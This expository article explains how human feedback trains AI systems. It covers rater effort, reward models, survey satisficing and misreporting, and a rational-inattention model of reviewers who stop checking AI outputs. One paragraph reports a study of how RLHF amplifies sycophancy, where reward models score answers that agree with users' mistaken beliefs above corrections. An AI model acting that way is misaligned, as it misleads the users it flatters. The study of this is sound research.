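# When people give AI systems good-enough feedback: effort, attention and what the system learns

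## How human feedback sets an AI system's objective, and what it costs to give

Human feedback is any human judgment that developers use to train or adjust an AI system. Someone picks the better of two answers, scores an answer, corrects a label, rewrites a draft or presses a thumbs-up button, and the developer turns that act into a training signal. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this feedback, because people find tact and helpfulness hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise.

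*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), an introduction to the field for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Anyone who follows the news can make this choice in seconds.

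The same click takes more effort when the question is harder. Suppose the prompt asks how much tax is due on the sale of a flat, and two six-paragraph answers come back. One reads better but applies an exemption that ended last year, which takes five minutes to discover on the tax office's website. A rater (a person, paid or volunteer, whom a developer asks to judge AI outputs) can spend the five minutes or pick the more fluent answer after thirty seconds. Either way, the developer receives one recorded preference and, unless the software also logged the time, can't tell from the record whether the choice was careful or quick.

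### The kinds of feedback and their price

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. Its most important distinction for effort is between reacting to something already on the screen, by comparing, rating or clicking thumbs up or down, and correcting it, which requires a person to imagine something better and then produce it.

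Comparisons are the usual feedback for training chatbots, and the time they take varies widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators needed just under a minute for a simple judgment of helpfulness or harmlessness, and about five times as long to explain their reasoning aloud afterwards. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, gave raters a demanding question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds, and also marking the good and bad passages, with reasons, raised the total to only 455. The extra step added far less time in the second study, most likely because raters had already done the thinking in order to choose, though talking through a decision is also slower than ticking boxes. Even after about seven minutes on each comparison, agreement between raters was only 0.47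 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

To rate an output, a person scores it on a scale or against a list of criteria. Ratings tend to take longer than comparisons because the rater must first decide what a "4" means. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work both ways, and comparing took less than half as long as scoring. Comparing also recovered the intended order of quality far better, although the team had created that order by prompting one model to write at three levels. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people spent 27.3 seconds rating a painting and 10.7 seconds on a comparison. Comparing is not always faster. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), expert raters had median times of 12 to 46 seconds per painting and 21 to 28 seconds per pair.

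Feedback costs more when it takes longer to give. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on a large set of preferences, put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for ten seconds to five minutes of work. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at about $48,500 for some 3,070 judgments, or roughly $16 each.

Corrections start from an AI system's suggestion, such as a proposed label that a worker confirms or replaces. In a video-labelling study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), this took 146 seconds on average, compared with 190 for labelling from scratch. Editing a whole draft takes more effort, and CH-Wang and colleagues cite its mental load as a reason it scales badly. Developers can hire people to do it. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), three to five annotators commented on the responses to each task, and a separate pool of workers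 then rewrote the responses. Users also edit AI drafts unpaid, but they do it to get an email sent, and they stop once the email is good enough to send.

Pressing a thumbs button takes a second, but hardly anyone does it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers through about 36,000 turns with a coding assistant and found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of the turns. They attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, and 10,337 cases of users repeating a question in the same sessions. Many users were therefore dissatisfied, but clicking "dislike" did nothing for them. The users who do click are self-selected, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes of thumbs data from the chatbot Claude, and their ratings probably over-represent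 very good and very bad answers.

### From one comparison to a learned objective

Training on comparisons commonly runs through a reward model, a second model that developers train on human judgments to score outputs. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer, and put in its place a layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. The developer then needs a rule that connects those numbers to human choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the log odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal the difference of their scores:

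P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 point gives 73%, and a gap of 2 points gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance.

Training on a label raises the reward model's score for the chosen answer and lowers its score for the other. The strength of this push is one minus the probability the model already gave that choice. Suppose the model scores the correct tax answer 1 point higher than the wrong one. A careful label for the correct answer pushes with strength 0.27, while a hurried label for the wrong answer pushes with strength 0.73, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. Correct labels therefore have to outnumber wrong ones to keep the gap at 1.

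The reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it learns whatever features predict raters' choices, which may include accuracy. If most raters judge long tax answers by fluency, fluency will predict their choices better than accuracy does, and the model's scores will depend more on fluency than on accuracy.

In the last stage, the chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The chatbot's learned objective is what it in effect learns to maximise, which can differ from what raters or users would want on reflection. Other methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate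 given texts, such as drafts that users have edited. Both still take the recorded human choice as the target.

### Settling for good enough

Satisficing means giving an answer that seems acceptable instead of doing the work needed for the best one. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. People satisfice partly because of respondent burden, the time and mental effort that a question requires.

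A default is the answer a person gives without checking anything, such as accepting the suggested label or picking the longer text. Rational inattention is a model from economics in which people choose how much to find out by weighing better decisions against the time and effort of getting information. The tax rater behaves sensibly under this model, because checking takes five minutes and the rater gains almost nothing from being right unless someone audits the labels.

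### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

How much this affects the trained system depends on whether the mistakes are random or favor one kind of answer. Suppose attentive raters prefer the better of two answers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 between the answers' fitted scores. If 20% of the raters choose at random instead, the better answer wins 68% of the votes and the gap shrinks to 0.78. The better answer still leads, and more labels make that lead more certain. If the same 20% instead pick the longer answer without reading, and the longer answer is the worse one, the better answer's share drops to 58% and the gap to 0.34. Once such raters make up more than about 32% of the pool, the worse answer gets the higher score, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not reverse this.

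Raters who toss a coin make random errors, while those who pick by length make systematic ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a milder systematic error, using illustrative numbers rather than measured ones. If 20% of labels come from raters whose choices lean 15 percentage points towards some feature, the overall preference moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward model fits a score gap of 0.12 where there should be none. With 100 labels, this 3-point shift would be hard to notice because chance alone moves the result by about 5 points. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by only about half a point, and the reward model learns the lean quite precisely. The paper's hypothesis concerns distressed raters, but the arithmetic is the same for hurried ones.

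Reward models also tolerate random error in experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, and its reward model stayed competitive with one trained on clean data. A systematic shift in how raters used the scale also did little harm. A consistent error spoils the ranking only if it favours some kind of answer over another.

Low effort can produce both random and systematic error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the rater and momentary lapses such as fatigue. All three appeared in a dataset of 500 language puzzles with four annotators each, and differences between items were the largest source. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, though the team inferred ambiguity from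 the annotations themselves, which inflates the figure. Low effort can contribute to all three kinds of error, since nearly everyone skips the check on a hard item, some raters skip it on every item, and others skip it late in a shift. Fatigue adds pure noise only when tired raters guess at random, because those who fall back on the same default make the same mistakes.

### Raters as survey respondents

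Survey researchers have studied this behaviour for decades, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that AI developers should draw on their research. A labelling task is much like a web survey, in that a person reads a prompt and clicks through answer options. Answering properly takes four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgment and mapping it onto the options. A respondent can cut any of these steps short. Survey researchers and AI developers also both need accurate responses from a pool of people who represent the relevant population.

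Surveys get better data from separate yes/no questions than from a tick-all-that-apply list, because people stop reading lists early. Christoph Kern and colleagues found the same in a 2023 experiment on labelling tweets. Annotators who judged hate speech and offensive language on separate screens flagged more of both than annotators who judged them on one screen, and models trained on their labels performed better. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey professionals by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), gives results for five screen designs. The share of tweets marked offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the choice of design alone changed model accuracy by about two percentage points.

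Not every finding from survey research applies to labelling. Some survey researchers fear that a "don't know" option invites people to stop thinking, but in one labelling experiment that included the option, fewer than 3% of labelers used it. Much of the position paper consists of hypotheses that have not yet been tested in this way. Labelling also differs from answering a questionnaire, which has a set end, because labelers judge long runs of similar items and often decide for themselves when to stop.

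The survey analogy is weakest in how the answers are used. A survey estimates an average or a share, so a 3-point lean among respondents gives a result that is 3 points off. A developer optimises a model against the answers, which can magnify a small difference. In the idealised version of that training, a score gap between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's gap of 0.12 and an illustrative β of 0.1, two answers that started out equally likely end up at 77% and 23%.

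Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured this kind of growth for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they collected 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and had public reward models score them. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a chatbot write several answers per prompt and kept the top-scoring one. Sycophancy rose with the number of answers to choose from on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and fell on the others. Because the experiment began with finished reward models, it cannot show whether raters favoured agreement out of conviction, politeness or haste.

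For any form of feedback, a developer needs to know how much effort people save when they settle for good enough. The developer also needs to know whether the shortcuts taken by voters, labelers, editors and hurried evaluators cause errors that vary randomly, or errors that lean in the same direction and shift the objective the system learns. If the objective does shift, the developer needs to know how to correct it.

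## Survey respondents who give shorter, easier answers

Survey researchers are better placed than AI developers to study low effort. They can ask thousands of people the same question in two formats, and for some facts, such as a person's past jobs, they can check the answers against official records. This lets them measure how often people give low-effort answers and in which direction the errors tend to go.

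### How respondents save effort

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, uses the term "optimiser" for a respondent who takes care over all four steps of answering. People may take this care out of altruism, because they enjoy a mental challenge, or to help a government make better decisions. These motives can fade before the survey ends, and some respondents feel they have done their share after a few answers. Others agreed to take part almost automatically and never cared much about accuracy.

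Krosnick distinguishes two degrees of satisficing. In weak satisficing, a person goes through all four steps but does each one less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, the person skips the two middle steps, retrieving information and forming a judgment, and picks an answer that will look reasonable. The wording of the question may suggest one, and otherwise the person picks arbitrarily.

Suppose a survey asks whether the local bus service has got better, got worse or stayed the same over the past year. An optimiser thinks back over several journeys. A weak satisficer remembers one late bus last week and answers "worse", which still carries a little information about the buses. A strong satisficer answers "the same", which is easy to defend, without thinking about the buses at all, so that answer carries no information about them.

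Three conditions make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Obscure wording, facts that are hard to recall, an interviewer who speaks quickly and distractions all make a task harder. Ability depends on a person's skill at complex thinking, whether they have thought about the topic before and whether they already hold an opinion on it. Motivation depends on how much people enjoy thinking, how much they care about the topic, whether they believe the survey will lead to anything useful, how tired they are and how the interviewer behaves. The rater with the two tax answers may well meet all three conditions, since most raters know little tax law.

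### The answers people settle for

The theory predicts particular shortcuts, and Krosnick's review gathers several decades of evidence on them. One is to take the first acceptable option. People who read a list on paper or a screen start at the top and tend to look for reasons in favour of each option. Survey designers usually list only sensible options, so people can think of a reason or two for almost any of them, and a person who wants to finish can stop there. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, each new option interrupts thinking about the one before, so the last option gets the most thought.

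The difference between written and spoken lists explained findings that had seemed inconsistent. For questions with distinct options, people chose an option more often when it came early in every written-list study that found an order effect, and when it came late in nearly all the spoken-list studies. The effects were larger among people with weaker cognitive skills, and Mathews found in 1927 that they grew as questions became harder and respondents became tired. In one experiment, a strong order effect disappeared when earlier questions had made people think about the topic.

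People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its opposite, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick estimates the average effect at about 10%.

Psychologists have usually attributed acquiescence to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference towards an interviewer of higher status. Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. Studies are about evenly split on whether people of lower status acquiesce more. People agree more when a question is hard, when researchers encourage them to guess, when they are tired, and when they are interviewed by telephone rather than face to face, which fits satisficing. But a person's tendency to agree is also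 fairly stable in the short run, correlating at about 0.75 with the same tendency a month later, though at only 0.35 after four years. Within one questionnaire, people's degree of agreement is more similar on neighbouring items than on distant ones, so a passing state of mind also seems to play a part.

Rating scales allow another shortcut. Someone asked to rate the importance of equality, freedom and happiness can mark all three "very important". This is more common among less educated respondents and towards the end of a questionnaire. A ranking prevents it because people have to put the items in order. Rankings take longer than ratings but are more reliable. Krosnick and Duane Alwin found that ratings became as valid as rankings once they removed the respondents who had given everything the same score, which suggests that those respondents caused the difference. Comparisons were usually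 the quicker method in the labelling studies described earlier, but picking one of two items is much less work than ranking a long list.

Respondents can also give safe answers, such as the midpoint of a scale, support for the status quo or "don't know". "Don't know" becomes more common late in a questionnaire, and less common when the survey has a prestigious sponsor or gives people an incentive to try. Offering "don't know" as an option does not make the remaining answers more reliable. When researchers press people who chose it for an opinion, the opinions are valid and predict other things about them, so many of these people did have an opinion. Others say "don't know" because they are torn, don't understand the question or would be embarrassed to answer honestly.

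Some results don't fit the theory. Order effects and acquiescence are no stronger among people who find the topic unimportant or are unsure of their opinion, although these people should be less motivated to think. On rating scales, order effects did not grow later in the questionnaire. Much of the supporting evidence comes from comparing people with stronger and weaker cognitive skills, who also differ in many other ways. The evidence that people satisfice because the task is difficult is more convincing than the evidence that they do so because they don't care about the topic.

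### Which shortcuts give an error a direction

The same shortcut can produce noise or bias depending on how the researcher orders the options. Suppose 60% of people favour option A over option B, but 20% of respondents take whichever comes first. If A always comes first, it gets 68% of the answers. If A always comes second, it gets 48% and loses. If the researcher shuffles the order, A gets 58%, because the inattentive respondents split evenly between the two options. Their answers still add noise, but they no longer favour one option.

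Acquiescence needs a different remedy, because it pushes answers toward agreement wherever a statement appears in the questionnaire. If the 52% and 42% above came from one survey, a researcher who asked only the original statement would report 52% support, and one who asked only its opposite would report 42%. Asking half the sample each version gives 47%, which is right if the tendency to agree is equally strong for both versions.

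Respondents who give every item the same rating shrink the measured differences between items without favouring any one of them. "Don't know" answers reduce the amount of data, and they bias the result if the people who give them would have answered differently from the rest.

### Learning to say no

Filter questions give people a direct reason to choose one answer over another. A survey might ask, "Have you ever held a part-time job?" A "yes" leads to more questions about dates, hours and industry, and a "no" skips them. In the interleafed format, the follow-up questions come immediately after each "yes", so respondents soon learn that a "yes" brings more questions. In the grouped format, respondents answer a set of filter questions before they see any follow-ups. When people give a false answer to shorten the interview, survey researchers call it motivated misreporting.

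Early experiments used questions about mental health and found fewer "yes" answers in the interleafed format. People may have been avoiding a painful subject as well as extra questions, so Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues used mostly harmless topics in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format* (2011). The difference between the formats generally remained. It grew as people worked through more filter questions, as it should if they learn from experience, and was larger when the follow-up questions were harder.

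A difference between formats doesn't show which is more accurate. People who say "yes" more often in the grouped format may be answering honestly, or they may be agreeing with one question after another without much thought. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by checking answers against official records, because careless agreement would add false "yes" answers in the grouped format, while motivated misreporting would remove true ones in the interleafed format.

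Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, made this check in a German telephone survey. They found strong support for motivated misreporting, less for acquiescence, and more accurate answers in the grouped format, though the misreporting did not always occur.

Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, report the size of the effect in that survey and in three other datasets. The German respondents were drawn from labour-market records and answered 18 filter questions about clothing purchases, jobs and sources of income, with four follow-up questions for each "yes". In every dataset, respondents were randomly assigned to a format.

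| Survey | Respondents | "Yes" answers, interleafed | "Yes" answers, grouped | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, telephone, 2011 | 1,200 | 37.9% | 42.4% | 4.5 |
| Netherlands, web, April 2012 | 3,767 | 36.6% | 42.9% | 6.3 |
| Netherlands, web, May 2012 | 3,601 | 35.6% | 43.3% | 7.7 |
| United States, face to face, 2013 | 304 | 46.2% | 49.5% | 3.3 |

(The published table appears to have its two row labels swapped, so the figures here follow the paper's text and regressions.) The American gap is small enough to be chance. In the German survey, the interleafed format produced about a tenth fewer "yes" answers, a drop of a little under one per person. Most people therefore answered most of the filter questions the same way in either format, but the differences all go in the same direction, towards fewer "yes" answers.

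Kreuter and colleagues also checked answers against records, but their result conflicts with the German one. They were surprised to find no evidence that grouping the filter questions reduced error. However, they could check only some of their items, and failing to find an improvement is weaker evidence than clearly finding one. Some of the extra "yes" answers may also be false. Fobia, Kephart and Nelson (2017), in *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, describe a respondent who reported the same purchases under more than one heading, then changed many answers to "no" when the follow-up questions made this clear. The grouped format is probably more accurate on the whole, but if mistakes like this are common, the improvement is smaller than the full difference in "yes" answers suggests.

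Grouping removes the temptation to lie by hiding the follow-up questions that a "yes" will bring, but it also makes those questions harder to answer. Kreuter and colleagues found more missing answers to the follow-up questions in the grouped format. The 59 interviews by Fobia and colleagues suggest why. People had to recall a purchase, go through other questions and then recall the purchase again. Some could not remember having said "yes", even after a reminder, and others described the wrong item. Of the 15 people who tried both formats, ten strongly preferred the interleafed one. The interviewers had no records to check the answers against, but the difficulty was plain from what people said.

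The same trade-off appears when a survey asks about repeated events, such as jobs. One format first asks how many jobs a person has had and then asks about each. The other asks about one job in detail and then whether there was another. In *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*, Eckman and Kreuter (2018) expected that the second format might help memory by taking people through their jobs one at a time, but might also tempt them to stop early. They randomly assigned the formats in a German web survey of 1,102 respondents and, for those who consented, compared the number of employers reported with social security records. The format that gave more accurate counts gave worse answers to the follow-up questions. People reported more jobs when asked for the total first, as the theory of motivated misreporting predicts.

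### What the missing answers do to a statistic

The US Consumer Expenditure Survey asks hundreds of questions about household purchases, and its data are used to calculate the official measure of inflation. The median first interview in 2018 lasted 75 minutes. Many sections use the interleafed format, and the National Research Council reported in 2013 that half of the survey's interviewers thought respondents frequently or very frequently learned that saying "yes" would lengthen the interview.

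The survey's budget did not allow an experiment inside it, so Eckman, in *Underreporting of Purchases in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey*, built a web survey that copied its questions on utilities, clothing and insurance, and randomly assigned 2,198 people to one of the two formats. Eckman used their answers to predict what 932 respondents in the real survey would have said if its filter questions had been grouped, and estimated that households underreported purchases in these three sections by about 5 percentage points.

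This figure is less certain than the German one because volunteers on a web panel may not react to the format in the same way as people talking to an interviewer. Eckman cites a separate American web survey with a gap of 11.4 points, compared with 3.3 points in the face-to-face survey, so a web-based estimate could be too high for interviews that mostly take place in person. The figure also depends on the grouped answers being the true ones, which the earlier studies disagree about. Even so, the direction of the error is clear. If people drop clothing more readily than electricity bills, the survey will also distort how households appear to divide their spending.

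### Tiredness and the order of questions

Researchers can't measure fatigue just by comparing early answers with late ones, because the questions differ too. One study of the Consumer Expenditure Survey found some evidence that people reported fewer purchases as the interview went on, but the content of the later sections could also explain the drop. Randomising the question order solves this problem, because the same question then comes early for some people and late for others.

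Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied long household surveys in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* An extra hour of interview raised the chance that a person skipped a question by 10 to 64% and lowered reported spending on food by 25%. A skipped purchase adds nothing to the total, so skipping can only make a household look poorer. If two teams surveyed villages that spend the same amount on food, but one team asked about food an hour later in the interview, a 25% effect would mean that team recorded $75 for every $100 the other recorded.

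Other results limit how far fatigue can explain bad answers. Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* reviews studies of the Consumer Expenditure Survey's later waves, when respondents already know that a "yes" brings more questions. Among more than 10,000 people who completed all four waves, answers did not get worse and tended to improve. People became more likely to give exact amounts and less likely to round. Practice may make the questions easier, which would be lower task difficulty in Krosnick's theory. The analysis left out anyone who quit before the fourth wave, so it covers the more willing respondents.

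Reluctance to take part is also a poor guide to who takes shortcuts. Bach and colleagues estimated how likely each person had been to respond to the survey and compared the least likely quarter of respondents with the most likely quarter. If reluctant people take more shortcuts, the gap between the two formats should be larger among them. It was not significantly larger in any of the four datasets. The American sample was too small to reveal much, but the Dutch samples each had about 1,800 people in this comparison.

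Answering a survey on a smartphone takes more effort because the screen is small and pages load more slowly. According to Eckman, people on smartphones were no more likely to misreport the filter questions to avoid follow-ups, but they answered the follow-ups less well, especially in the grouped format. The number of "yes" answers alone would not have shown this drop in quality.

### Predictions for feedback on AI systems

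Raters and users differ from survey respondents in many ways, including who pays them and what they want from the task. The survey evidence still supports four predictions, some more strongly than others.

1. People will avoid the answer that triggers more work. If one click accepts an AI system's suggestion and a rejection opens a box for the correction, people will accept some suggestions that they would have rejected had both answers taken the same effort. This prediction has the best support, because the filter experiments assigned formats at random and the German one checked the answers against records. Those experiments also suggest that the effect will be modest, a few percentage points in most surveys. A developer can test for it by giving some people a form on which accepting and rejecting take equally long.

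2. People will lean on defaults. They will keep the label already on the screen, choose the first acceptable answer or give everything the same middling score. To test this, a developer can change the default at random and see whether the answers follow it. Shuffling the order of two answers turns a preference for the first into noise, but it can't remove a bias towards accepting suggestions when every item arrives with one.

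3. People will judge by cheap cues. Someone who doesn't check whether an answer is true can still see that it is long, fluent or confident. Krosnick's strong satisficers look for a cue in the wording of the question, so the step to judging a chatbot by its style is a short one, but the survey experiments did not test it. The prediction fails if raters choose the better answer just as often when the worse one is longer or more polished.

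4. People will do all of this more on hard items and late in a session. The part about hard items has firmer support than the part about time, since returning survey respondents often improved with practice. Shuffling the items would separate the two, because each item would then reach some raters early and others late. If the part about hard items holds, human judgments will be least reliable on the questions that take the most work to check, and those are often the ones where a developer most needs them.

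## A reviewer who pays for attention: when checking stops

Survey research shows which shortcuts people take, but not how reliable an AI system has to be before a sensible reviewer stops checking it. Economists have a formula for that. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like a slow phone line. The measure of capacity comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, so economists call this the Shannon model. Later versions replace the fixed limit with a penalty for each unit of information, which lets people look harder when more is at stake. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved that version for a choice among a few options, which is the kind of choice a reviewer faces.

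### The price of looking

The numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer sees AI outputs one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Accepting a correct output or rejecting a wrong one is worth 2 to the reviewer, and a mistaken verdict is worth 0. Before looking at an output, the reviewer knows only q, the share of outputs that are correct.

The reviewer's uncertainty about an output is its entropy:

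H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Entropy is highest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.69, and falls to 0.50 at q = 0.8 and 0.33 at q = 0.9. The unit is the nat, and the answer to one fair yes/no question carries 0.69 nats. Looking at the output changes the reviewer's belief and, on average, lowers the entropy. The average fall is the mutual information, I. With λ as the price of a nat, the reviewer chooses how to look so as to make this as large as possible:

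expected value of the verdict − λ × I

In the example, λ is 1. A reviewer who checks every 50–50 case until certain earns 2, minus 0.69 for attention, for a net of 1.31. A reviewer who checks less carefully and gets 88% of verdicts right earns 1.76, minus 0.33 for attention, for a net of 1.43, the highest possible in this example.

The reviewer can check one figure, read only the conclusion, go through every line or look in any other way, and the effort depends only on how much information they get. Matějka and McKay give a reason for measuring effort this way. Suppose a person learns by asking yes/no questions that each take the same effort. If they choose the questions well, the expected number of questions is proportional to the mutual information.

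### The choice rule

Matějka and McKay showed that a person who solves this problem chooses at random, but with exact odds:

P(action i in a given state) = Pᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)

Here vᵢ is what action i pays in that state, Pᵢ is how often the person takes action i over all states, and the sum runs over every available action. The reviewer has two actions. If A is the overall share of outputs they accept, the rule becomes

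P(accept a correct output) = A e² / (A e² + 1 − A)

P(accept a wrong output) = A / (A + (1 − A) e²)

When A is one half, both formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry curve with a score gap of 2, and the reviewer is right 88% of the time on both correct and wrong outputs. (*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) starts from the same problem for a person choosing between two AI answers.) When A is higher, every output gets a head start, correct or wrong. The reviewer's best A depends on q, so the head start grows as the AI improves.

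### Where checking stops

Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, give the condition under which a person never takes some action. For each kind of output, subtract the payoff of accepting from the payoff of rejecting, divide by λ, and raise e to that power. If the average over all outputs is 1 or less, the reviewer does best to accept everything unseen. For a correct output the difference is −2, which gives 0.135. For a wrong output it is +2, which gives 7.389. The reviewer therefore stops looking when

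0.135q + 7.389(1 − q) ≤ 1

and this holds once q reaches 0.88. By the same reasoning, the reviewer rejects everything unseen when q is 0.12 or less.

When q is between those limits, the reviewer checks the output, and the chance that it is correct is always 0.88 after a decision to accept and 0.12 after a decision to reject. Dean and Neligh (2018) describe this property of the Shannon model in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. A change in q alters how often the reviewer reaches each verdict, but not how sure they are of it.

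Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the reviewer handles 100 outputs, so 20 are wrong. For confidence levels of 0.88 and 0.12 to average 0.80, the reviewer has to accept about 89 outputs. Twelve per cent of those 89, or 10.7, are wrong, so the reviewer accepts 53% of the errors.

| AI accuracy | Nats of information bought | Share of errors accepted | Wrong outputs accepted per 100 | Share of errors accepted if rejecting costs 1 | Wrong outputs accepted per 100 if rejecting costs 1 |
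|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 12% | 6.0 | 54% | 27.2 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 30% | 9.1 | 100% | 30.0 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 53% | 10.7 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 90% | 0 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 95% | 0 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 |

When an AI improves from 50% to 80% correct, its errors fall from 50 to 20 per hundred outputs, but the number the reviewer misses rises from 6 to 10.7. The reviewer uses the whole improvement to reduce effort, and still gets 88% of verdicts right. The number of missed errors falls only after the reviewer has stopped checking and the AI keeps improving.

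The reviewer's mistakes also become biased towards acceptance as the AI improves. When the AI is 50% accurate, the reviewer wrongly accepts 12% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects 12% of the good ones, so the mistakes are just noise. When the AI is 80% accurate, the reviewer accepts 53% of the bad outputs and rejects only 1.6% of the good ones, so the labels favour whatever the AI already produces. A developer who used the acceptance rate to estimate the AI's accuracy would get 89% when it is really 80%, and 100% when it is really 90%.

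### When rejecting means writing the answer

Now suppose that rejecting costs 1, because the reviewer must then supply the right answer, as crowdworkers do when they correct AI-suggested labels. Rejecting a wrong output now pays 1 instead of 2, and rejecting a correct one pays −1 instead of 0. The two differences become +1 and −3, and the condition for accepting unseen becomes

0.050q + 2.718(1 − q) ≤ 1

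The threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.64, and the last two columns of the table show the effects. Even when the AI is right only half the time, the reviewer accepts 54% of the errors and rejects 1.5% of the correct outputs. At 70% accuracy, the reviewer stops checking and accepts the 30 wrong outputs in every hundred.

A cost of 1 is half the value of a right verdict, which may be more than most correction boxes impose. With a cost of 0.1, the share of errors accepted rises from 12% to 14% at 50% accuracy, and from 53% to 61% at 80%. The rise at 50% accuracy is closer to the few percentage points that separated the two formats in most of the survey experiments on filter questions. The larger rise at 80% suggests that the same small cost does more damage when the AI is good, because the reviewer was already close to giving up on checking.

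### Trust, stakes and other models of checking

The q in these formulas is what the reviewer believes, which may be wrong. A reviewer who thinks an AI is right 90% of the time accepts everything. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, 30 wrong outputs per hundred get through, compared with 9 for a reviewer who knew the true figure. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that mistaken beliefs do extra harm in this theory because they also determine where people look, and a person who has stopped looking has no chance to discover the mistake.

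A threshold for checking also appears in models that don't use Shannon's measure of information. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), every check takes the same effort, and people ignore the AI's answer when their confidence in it is low, verify it when their confidence is moderate and trust it when their confidence is high. They start to trust it when the expected damage from a wrong answer falls below the effort of a check. If a check takes 1 unit of effort and a trusted error does 10 units of damage, they trust answers they are more than 90% sure of. In *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers check only the drafts whose warning signs put the risk of error above a threshold. Each minute of checking delays the tasks waiting behind it, so a check causes more total delay when the queue is longer.

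*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search through a draft. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes later on. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. This threshold is much stricter than the reviewer's 12% because much more is at stake. The Shannon model would give the same threshold if a right verdict were worth about 4.8 instead of 2. Above the threshold, Lijo's careful worker lets errors through in a constant 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is. Here too, a better AI saves time first and reduces escaped errors only once its error rate falls below the threshold.

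Lijo also calculates that someone who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes once the consequences of missed errors are counted. To test the idea, Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as errors became more common, though it switched between checking almost everything and almost nothing rather than adjusting gradually. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. People might respond less neatly than an AI whose prompt spells out the tradeoff.

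### How Simon's satisficer differs

Herbert Simon's satisficer has a target, the aspiration level, and stops on reaching it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough.

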